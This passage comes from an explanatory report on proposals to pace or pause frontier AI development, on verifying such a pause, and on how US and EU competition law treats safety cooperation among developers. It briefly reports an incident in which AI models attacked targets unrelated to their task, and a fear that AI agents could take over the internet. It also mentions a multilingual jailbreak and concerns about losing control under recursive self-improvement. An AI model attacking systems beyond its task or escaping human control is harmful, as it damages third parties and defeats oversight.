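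FINRA and INPO have always been backed by a regulator, so they support the case for self-regulation alongside a regulator but offer little support for self-regulation alone. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical argument for starting with voluntary reviews, but said that Hassabis's plan needed "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones, with independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Hassabis had written only that formal rules "could quickly follow" once the tests had been shown to work. The Authority's founders could name a date, or a level of test reliability, at which they would ask Congress to make the reviews compulsory.

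## Agreements to slow or pause development

Even if every frontier developer ran the same tests for dangerous abilities, a failed test might hold back only the model that failed. Other developers could keep building models with the same ability. A coordinated pause would make them stop or slow down too.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed a scheme in which a failed test starts a pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) calls it the most developed proposal for pausing.

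### From a failed test to a restart

The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops further work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models.
4. Researchers study the capability and look for ways to make it less dangerous.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

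Suppose developer A finds that its new model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. A stops work on the model and notifies B and C. B is training a model of about the same strength, so it stops too. C's model is much weaker, so C continues. Two months later, A's researchers find that removing certain material from the training data weakens the ability. A and B make the change, and they resume work after their models pass the test.

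With the third step, A loses less if it fails its test. If A had to stop alone, B could overtake it, so A would be tempted to choose an easy test. If B stops as well, A stays ahead of it, though B now has a reason to argue that its model isn't similar. C gains the most. If it was four months behind A, it may be only two months behind when A resumes.

False alarms would be expensive because each one could stop development at every company in the agreement. Suppose five developers each test a model four times a year, and each test has a 2% chance of failing a safe model. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 33%. If a pause began only after a second, independent test had also failed, the chance of a mistaken pause would drop below 1%. But the second test would take time and would sometimes clear a dangerous model.

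### How firmly developers would have to commit

Felstead compares three versions of the scheme and adds that a law could require the same thing.

| Version | What it demands of each developer | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides for itself whether to stop, under public pressure | A developer that expects its rivals to continue can ignore the pressure |
| Contracts with a common auditor | Each hires the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | The auditor needs access to every company's models, and one company's failure still holds back another's product |
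| A formal agreement | The developers promise one another to stop under stated conditions | Competition law may forbid it |
| A legal duty | Each must stop when a model passes a threshold written into law | Legislatures are slow, and the law does not bind developers abroad |

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. No lab paused, and Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

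A common auditor would solve part of that problem, because each developer would know that the others faced the same tests. The auditor could also tell B to stop without describing A's model, though B could probably guess whose model had failed.

Felstead sees little legal risk in voluntary pausing, which involves no agreement. The auditor contracts and the formal agreement are riskier. Commitments, notifications, checks and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove that competitors have made an agreement.

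### What the agreement would have to specify

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the Anthropic Institute set out conditions for a credible pause in AI development. Several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. An agreement also needs a defined scope and a penalty for breaking it.

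| Term | Wording that invites a dispute | Wording that someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model becomes dangerous | A model helps novices complete four of the six stages of a named laboratory test, on two separate occasions |
| Scope | Work on similar models | All training runs above a stated amount of computing, and all use of the failed model in AI research |
| End | When it is safe to continue | The model passes a new version of the test, or 90 days go by and the panel does not extend the pause |
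| Judge | The developers will consult one another | A panel of five named experts, none of them paid by a developer, rules within ten days |
| Verification | The developers will keep one another informed | Outside evaluators at each company can see the records of all large computing jobs |
| Penalty | The developers will treat breaches seriously | A company that breaks the agreement loses a deposit, and the others may resume at once |

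An agreement to slow or pause development can easily be too narrow. If it only prohibits training new models, developers can often still improve existing ones by giving them better tools or more time to work on each problem. Prohibiting all such improvements, however, could also block fixes that make the models safer.

Deciding when a pause should end is difficult because nobody knows in advance whether researchers can fix the problem that prompted it. A pause that lasts until the model passes a safety test could last for years, and few companies would agree to that. A pause that expires automatically could end before the problem is fixed. Giving a panel the power to extend the pause is a compromise, but the panel would then control much of the industry's revenue, and every developer would lobby it.

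Letting the other companies resume development is a believable penalty and easy to carry out, since they would want to resume anyway. But it also restarts the race just when a company has shown that it will cheat. A deposit avoids this only if it is larger than the profit from cheating, which could be billions of dollars for a frontier developer.

### What outsiders could check

Anthropic thinks a breach of an agreement to pause would be much harder to detect in AI than in other technologies, and detecting a breach is a lower standard than verifying that everyone has stopped. It compares training runs with missile silos, which are far harder to hide. The equipment used for training also has ordinary uses, and a company that secretly continued while others paused could take the lead.

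| Activity | What an outsider could establish | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Where the large data centres are and roughly how much electricity they use | What the chips are doing, since the same chips can train models and answer customers' questions |
| Training runs | When large runs start and stop, if the company opens its job records | Runs at an undisclosed site, or runs disguised as other work |
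| Use of AI in research | Which staff can use a model, and how heavily they use it | Whether their work improves safety, capability or both |
| Releases | Whether a new model is on sale | Use of a stronger model inside the company |

A company's total computing use reveals little about whether it is doing a large training run. In a made-up example, a training run needs 100,000 chips for 60 days. A company with a million chips could do the same computing by using 5% of them, or 50,000 chips, for 120 days. Customer demand could easily vary by more than that, so the electricity bill would look normal. An evaluator who could read the job records would be more likely to notice the run.

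Releases are the easiest to verify because anyone can see them. But a ban on releases alone would still let developers use their strongest models to build stronger ones, which was Anthropic's main worry.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on each developer to give outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like that of an employee (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff in a similar way.

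Embedded evaluators could make a pause much easier to verify among companies that accept them. They could tell rivals whether a company was complying without revealing its research. They would still depend on the company to show them all its data centres, and they could not see what a researcher worked out on paper during the pause and saved for afterwards. Every participant would need an embedded evaluator, because one at Anthropic could not tell whether Google had stopped.

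The Anthropic Institute cited the US-Soviet Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that verification can work for complex technologies. It added that verification systems and the trust behind them took decades to build, and that AI developers do not have that long. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* likewise describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control.

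### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

The June essay was about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding to its software. The length of tasks that AI models could reliably complete alone was doubling about every four months, whereas it had previously doubled every seven.

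Anthropic also described an experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic was concerned that rare faults in today's models could compound as each model built the next, until people lost control.

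The Institute wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Anthropic expected that it would pause if systems existed to verify compliance and other developers near the frontier verifiably paused too. The commitment was weak because Anthropic did not promise to pause and the verification systems did not exist, but a market leader had still named a condition under which it would stop work on its main product.

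The next call came from employees, whose statement *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and forms of governance "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by Fist and Khan in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*. It also acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories were asking for the means to slow down if that became necessary. People who thought a slowdown was premature could therefore sign the statement.

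The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). In akrolsmir's copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list (2026), 267 of them are anonymous. By 2 August, the statement had 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another AI company (Willison, 2026). Amodei also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Axios reported that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

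Pachocki soon went further, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his alarm at the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's models had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over the entire internet by turning other people's computers into a network it controlled.

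He proposed three steps, which developers and governments need not take in strict order:

- Every frontier developer would accept embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while taking the problems of verification seriously.

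Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm they had. He did not mean halting training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026, he believed that an extra year or two of research before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

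The other companies responded the same day. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Hassabis also agreed publicly, according to Huamani (2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

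These statements fell well short of the agreement described above. Amodei's essay proposed a method of verification, but none of the statements set a trigger, an end date, a judge or a penalty. Even so, subscribers sued the four companies within a week, and Amodei and Altman disagreed over whether developers needed an exemption from competition law before they could begin.

### What companies had done by December 2026

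Every pause or delay that a frontier developer had announced by early December was its own decision. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Anthropic took several steps in the autumn, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes:

- It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its security and safety work was not ready.
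- It postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.
- It promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable.

Anthropic said no incident had caused the training delay. It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival were three months behind, the delay would use up almost half of Anthropic's lead.

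The 14-day waiting period is a much smaller concession. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from far more powerful AI. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for in September.

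Even those totals are too high, because researchers can use the previous model while they wait. METR found that AI help had made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one multiplies it by 2.5, researchers would do as much in 14 days with the old model as in 11.2 days with the new one, so a 14-day wait would set them back by less than three days. Anthropic described the waiting period as an experiment and said it might extend it.

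The companies had taken some common steps on oversight. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that an accord the White House drew up encouraged similar measures across the industry. These measures could later help developers verify a pause, but they do not slow development by themselves.

In the same essay, Amodei rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". In June, his company's institute had wanted the world to be able to pause temporarily. The two positions are compatible if the pause is short, verified and international, but by November Amodei was asking for something milder.

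### Losing ground to careless companies

Anthropic has said that slowing down could make everyone less safe if the least cautious developers use the time to catch up. A company that pauses alone may only change which company leads, in which case its rivals build the same technology with fewer precautions and it has less influence.

This is a good argument against a long pause by one company. It is weaker against a short delay by a leading company, which can use part of its lead to work on safety and still be ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports such a delay if the danger is high enough. The argument is also weaker when every company near the front accepts the same limits, although C in the earlier example would still catch up.

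Amodei argues that restraint can spread through competition. When Anthropic hires someone who was attracted by one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this effect but notes that candidates may praise a practice because they want the job. He also objects that Anthropic's strategy requires the company to race towards more powerful AI while setting an example, which encourages others to do both. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field.

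### If China does not join

An agreement among American companies would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Axios reported fears that if only the United States slowed down, the lead would pass to China, whose openly released models were catching up. Anyone can download and run such models, so their developers could not make every user observe a pause.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power, not a research lead of a few months. As AI takes over more research, computing power increasingly determines how many AI researchers a country can run and how many experiments they can do at once. On this view, the United States could slow down for a while and still be able to catch up.

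Parrack considers the objection that the American advantage in computing power is smaller if China can combine its computing power and the United States can't. If six American companies shared nine units equally and China put its one unit into a single project, each American company would have only 1.5 times as much as that project. A long pause would also give China time to buy or build more chips.

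Amodei wants the United States to keep its restrictions on chip exports while it seeks cooperation with China on safety. The restrictions make that cooperation harder, since a government that can't buy the best chips may see a pause as another attempt to keep it behind. Amodei also welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline is a more realistic start than a pause, because each side can use it without slowing its own development.

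### A sudden jump after the pause

A pause on training may make later development more dangerous if companies keep building data centres. If the computing power available to a developer doubles every year, its first model after a two-year pause could use four times as much as its last. Without the pause, the developer would probably have trained an intermediate model, and might have discovered a dangerous tendency while the model was still weak enough to control. New ideas for training could accumulate in the same way.

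Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China also agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres they may build. It argues that recursive self-improvement depends on huge additions of capacity, so even a rough limit would cause a significant delay. Such a limit would be easier to check than a limit on training, because large data centres are hard to hide. But it would hold back medicine, ordinary software and every other use of the same machines.

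After a pause, developers could restart in stages, with a cap on the size of the first training run and new tests before each larger one. The company with the most idle chips would have the strongest reason to break the cap, so someone would have to keep verifying compliance after the pause officially ended.

The longer the pause, the larger the jump. At the same rate of growth, a six-week delay would add only about 8% to the computing power available for the next model. This objection is therefore weak against what Anthropic did in the autumn, but much stronger against a complete stop lasting years.

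### Who gains from a slowdown

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Amodei called for a slower race when his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. The employees' statement in July had drawn similar complaints. The AI Daily Brief, which thought the criticisms had merit, reported that some critics called the statement an attempt at regulatory capture, while others asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that the industry could stop on its own.

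The second complaint has a fairly good answer, since a company that stops alone may lose its customers without making the world safer. The complaint about capture is harder to dismiss, because if everyone stopped for a year, today's leaders would keep their position while newcomers paid for computing power they could not use to catch up.

A critic quoted by Willison (2026) in June proposed testing sincerity by asking the lab with the top model to agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. The leader would then stop pulling ahead, and power would be more evenly spread. However, the pause at the frontier would last only until a second lab caught up, and giving everyone access to the strongest model could be dangerous.

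Anthropic's waiting period applies this idea for two weeks at a time. Amodei has also outlined a federal law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, letting elected officials decide how fast companies may go. If the law copied the wording of Anthropic's promise, it would restrict only models that advance the frontier. It would mostly delay the leading company, and a developer still catching up could use its new models immediately.

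## What competition law allows

A federal speed limit on AI development would bind each developer separately, so no company would need an agreement with its rivals. If the companies chose the limit together, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, would apply. Section 1 also covers warnings, tests of each other's models and joint standards, but these are much easier to defend in court than an agreement to pause development.

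### How American courts judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which dates from 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, since a company that promises its goods to one buyer can't sell them to another. Courts therefore interpret the law as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints.

The plaintiff must first prove an agreement. A company that acts alone does not violate Section 1, even if it copies a rival. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that regional telephone companies had conspired to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company could have had its own reasons for staying out. An agreement doesn't have to be in writing, though. A court can infer one from messages, meetings and behaviour that would make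 little sense without one.

The court then chooses a test. It usually treats agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output as per se illegal, which means it condemns them without examining their reasons or effects. It judges most other agreements under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices. The companies can reply that the agreement also helps competition, perhaps by making a new product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

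The choice of test often decides the case. Under the per se rule, the plaintiff needs to prove little more than the agreement itself. Under the rule of reason, the two sides may spend years arguing over economic evidence, and defendants usually win.

The Justice Department and the FTC enforce federal antitrust law, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue too. A private plaintiff who wins normally receives three times the damage they suffered. As Felstead notes, private plaintiffs bring most American antitrust cases, so a company that has satisfied both federal agencies can still be sued.

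Informal encouragement from the government is not a defence either. In the 1930s, major oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known about it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court said the companies would have had no immunity even if officials had "winked at" their programmes. AI developers therefore can't defend an agreement among themselves on standards by saying that the White House told them to make it.

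### Warning a rival about a vulnerability

Courts generally judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, and a warning about a jailbreak is easy to defend because the recipient remains free to set its own prices and release dates, and its customers get a safer product. In 2000 the Justice Department told the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, that it had no plans to challenge an exchange of information about cyberattacks among energy companies. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law was not an obstacle to legitimate sharing of such information, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

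When developers share safety information, the legal risk comes mainly from what else is in the message. Suppose developer A tells developer B that its model drops its safeguards when a user splits a request across several languages, and attaches 20 examples and a filter. Sharing this should not raise a competition concern. If A adds that it is holding back its next model until October and hopes B will do the same, it creates a legal risk because it has revealed a release date and invited B to delay a product.

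Developers can probably tell one another which accounts seem to be copying their models through distillation. An agreement among them to refuse service to the same customer would be harder to defend, because a court might treat it as a boycott, which can be per se illegal. Each developer could avoid that problem by examining the evidence and deciding for itself whether to refuse service.

### Testing a rival's unreleased model

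Cross-testing resembles joint research, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason. A rival's staff may find faults that the developer's own staff missed, and customers benefit when the developer fixes them.

A developer that tests a rival's unreleased model may also learn what the rival will sell next and when. Suppose OpenAI discovered in June that Anthropic's next model was weak at programming and would not appear until September. OpenAI could then keep its prices high over the summer without discussing them with Anthropic. This is easier in a market with only a few strong competitors, such as frontier AI.

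Companies planning to merge face a similar problem, and they often let a "clean team" of outsiders or isolated employees examine sensitive data. OpenAI could likewise assign testers who have no part in pricing or product planning and who tell others only about the safety failures they find.

A promise to delay release until the tests were complete would need more care, because it would give one company some control over a competitor's product. Courts are more lenient towards a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs. A 14-day wait might qualify if testers needed that long, but a wait until the rival was satisfied probably would not.

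OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models in 2025. Felstead suggests they may have feared scrutiny from regulators, but either company could also have wanted to keep its next product secret from its closest competitor.

### Setting standards together

Courts usually apply the rule of reason to joint standards, which can make products safer and easier to compare. The main danger is that companies will use them to keep out a competitor.

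In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, learned that the National Fire Protection Association might approve plastic conduit in its electrical code. Many local governments adopt that code as law. The steel companies recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to give the largest of these companies immunity from antitrust liability. It accepted that private standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedures prevent companies with a financial interest from biasing the result.

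Joint standards can also discourage companies from competing on safety. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American car makers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme on pollution-control equipment to delay installing it. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers could face similar claims if they agreed not to test any model for more than 30 days. A 30-day minimum that left each developer free to test for longer would carry less legal risk.

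A shared rule against releasing any model that fails a test comes closer to an agreement to limit output. The companies would have a better defence if an independent body ran the test, the rule covered only specific dangers, and each developer decided for itself whether to adopt it. But a rule that developers can decline is less likely to stop a dangerous release.

### Agreeing to pause

In a coordinated pause, competitors agree not to make or sell something. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that agreements to limit output are so likely to harm competition that courts ordinarily condemn them without further inquiry.

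The same case may help developers a little. The NCAA, which runs American college sport, had limited how many football games its members could televise. The Court applied the rule of reason anyway, because teams can't play one another without agreeing on some rules. Felstead points out that judges may also avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of agreement, and a pause in AI development would be new to them.

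But AI companies already sell models without agreeing to pause, so they don't need an agreement the way a sports league needs rules. The NCAA also lost, even under the rule of reason, because the Court found that its television plan raised prices and reduced output without enough benefit to competition.

A court might also refuse to count safety as a benefit. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned an association that barred its members from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The association argued that competition on price would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, so engineers could not justify the ban by arguing that competition was bad in their profession.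 Developers who defended a pause by arguing that racing makes AI dangerous would be making much the same argument.

The companies could argue more narrowly that a well-tested model is a better product and that customers will buy more AI if they trust it. A court can weigh such benefits, but it would ask why each company couldn't test its own model properly without an agreement. The companies would have to answer that anyone who stopped alone would lose customers to a rival that continued, and they would then have returned to the defence that failed in 1978.

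Felstead thinks a court might still treat frontier AI differently, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought the product. An independent auditor and objective tests would strengthen the case for the rule of reason. The argument seems reasonable, but a company that relied on it would risk triple damages on a question no court has answered.

Felstead adds in a longer analysis that if OpenAI kept its 2018 promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it, a court might treat the arrangement as an agreement to limit output.

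### Cooperation under European law

European competition law gives companies a more explicit way to justify an agreement. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty on how the Union functions prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A coordinated pause would fit that description closely. However, an agreement that restricts competition is still lawful if it meets four conditions:

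- It improves products or their distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- It gives consumers a fair share of the benefit.
- It contains no restriction that the benefit doesn't require.
- It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

Hua and Belfield (2021) examined cooperation between AI developers under these rules. They described a basic conflict between research on AI cooperation, which often assumes that intense competition can make companies neglect safety, and competition law, which assumes that competition benefits society. They considered proposals ranging from joint safety research to standards and certification, and wanted developers to deal with the legal problems before any investigation.

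In 2023, the European Commission replaced some of the rules they had relied on. Its regulation on joint research now exempts many agreements between competitors whose combined market share is at most 25%. As Felstead notes, the regulation states that joint research is most likely to promote progress when each company contributes complementary skills, which fairly describes cross-testing. But the leading AI developers together probably have more than 25% of any relevant market, so they would have to justify their agreement under the four conditions. An agreement to limit output would lose the exemption whatever the companies' market share.

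The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are most favorable to standards. A standard will normally not restrict competition if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and every company can use it on fair terms. A private body with three founders could meet these conditions, but only if it opened its procedures to others. The guidelines are stricter about sharing information, and companies that tell one another about future prices or output can break the law just by doing so.

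One chapter covers sustainability agreements, such as those that reduce pollution. It lets companies count a benefit to society if most of the customers who would pay for it also benefit. This could suit AI safety, because anyone who subscribes to a chatbot would also benefit from avoiding a catastrophe. The chapter was not written with AI in mind, though, and the developers would have to show how much a pause reduced the risk. They would also have to meet the fourth condition, which would be difficult if every leading developer had stopped.

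The Dutch regulator rejected the chicken producers' animal-welfare agreement after concluding that shoppers valued the improvements at less than their cost. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The car makers had begun with lawful technical meetings. An AI pause would have the opposite aim, to make products safer. But the case shows that European regulators treat a secret agreement about technical development as a cartel even when it doesn't mention prices.

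European companies generally have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful, though they can ask the Commission for informal guidance on a new question. A company that judges wrongly can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

### Have companies actually been deterred?

Cross-testing, incident sharing and jointly built test models would probably survive a legal challenge, so Felstead's concern is the uncertainty. Evan Miller, of the law firm V&E, puts more weight on what companies can already do. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller says existing law gives them several routes to collective safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. The two disagree more about how much harm the uncertainty does than about the law itself.

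A small risk of a lawsuit can stop a useful project. To use invented figures, suppose a joint test would save a developer $5 million by catching a fault early, but its lawyers see a 2% chance of a lawsuit costing $500 million. The expected legal cost is $10 million, so the lawyers might advise against the test despite a 98% chance that no lawsuit would follow. If official guidance reduced the chance of a lawsuit to 0.5%, the expected cost would fall to $2.5 million and the test would be worth running.

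The best evidence that antitrust law has deterred cooperation is Meserole's testimony to Congress, quoted in Just Security, which describes a specific conversation that companies avoided. He said that members of the Frontier Model Forum had needed "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it. Treating the two topics differently makes legal sense, because a joint response could turn into a boycott.

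Just Security says that in off-the-record meetings, employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers. It argues that the law is too unclear for those lawyers to let technical staff directly contact their counterparts at other companies. A 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI made a similar prediction. Smaller companies may be even more cautious, since they have fewer lawyers to review a proposal.

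Most of this evidence comes from people who want the law to change. Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from an exemption. The Just Security article was written by people who had developed an earlier legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which then advised the sponsors of a bill they support. The article discloses this, but its examples still come from advocates. It also acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries limit cooperation. A company that doesn't want to help a rival can blame its lawyers instead of saying so.

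The companies' behaviour is mixed evidence on whether antitrust law deters them from cooperating. They have signed an information-sharing agreement, tested one another's models and planned a standards body. When Amodei asked for legal protection in September, Altman replied, "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption". Felstead observed in 2025 that no frontier developer seemed to have asked the Justice Department to review a safety collaboration, although nothing prevented it. A company that was eager to cooperate and feared only antitrust law might have asked for a review. But the department can take months to answer, and it may decline to.

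So antitrust law has probably narrowed some discussions, especially about joint action against distillation, but nobody has shown that it is the main reason developers share so little. Better evidence would not be hard to collect. The Forum could report how many proposed exchanges its members' lawyers had rejected over antitrust concerns, without revealing their contents. Researchers could also check whether companies shared fewer cybersecurity warnings during the periods when the law protecting such sharing had lapsed.

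### Washington's response in 2026

For more than 20 years, companies could consult joint Justice Department and FTC guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policy and did not reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the FTC and later its chair, voted against the withdrawal.

In February 2026 the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into whether to write new guidance. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the Law Reform Institute, and scholars at the American Enterprise Institute and the Mercatus Center asked for guidance that would cover AI security. Several of these organisations usually favour free markets, so the request did not come only from people who worry about catastrophic AI risk. In April the acting head of the Justice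 Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted the United States to be a giant in AI without companies breaking the law on information sharing and collaboration (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

Some members of Congress preferred an antitrust exemption. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* contains one that Representative Bob Latta proposed in June for the annual defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in that legislation earlier in the year. On 23 July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a separate bill, which Latta and Representative George Whitesides led in the House. A Google executive praised its "clear rules of the road" in a statement published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026).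 Neither the defence bill exemption nor the separate bill seems to have become law by early December.

The debate became more hostile in September, when companies asked for antitrust protection while also talking about slowing down. In an essay of 12 September, Amodei suggested that the government issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani). Three days later, Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. He had defended general guidelines for collaboration in 2024, so he was apparently suspicious of this request, not of cooperation between competitors in general.

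According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. This would allow much more than a waiver that only let them talk to each other. In October the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect the companies' position from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse.

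The suspicion is reasonable, because an exemption for a slowdown could protect the leaders' profits whether or not it made anyone safer. But the suspicion applies much less to an exemption for sharing jailbreaks. The companies may have made that easier request harder to grant by asking for both exemptions at once, or by letting officials think they had.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published answers from a panel of antitrust specialists to a question about agreements among AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. One said industries had long used safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Another warned that if agencies began to weigh safety against competition, they would have no clear reason to exclude other social goals. At least one was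 willing to consider an exemption, fearing that explicit coordination without one would start a slippery slope.

The survey is useful for its arguments but weak as a measure of expert opinion. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and quotes seven answers without saying who gave them. It describes the balance of opinion with words such as "most" rather than numbers. It also offered two ready-made positions, one of which combined an exemption with guidance, although several respondents wanted only the guidance. The question was about slowdowns, so the answers provide little evidence of what the experts would think of an exemption for private warnings.

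### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies formed an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, when the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly supported Amodei's call for a slower pace. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress would reduce the value of their subscriptions.

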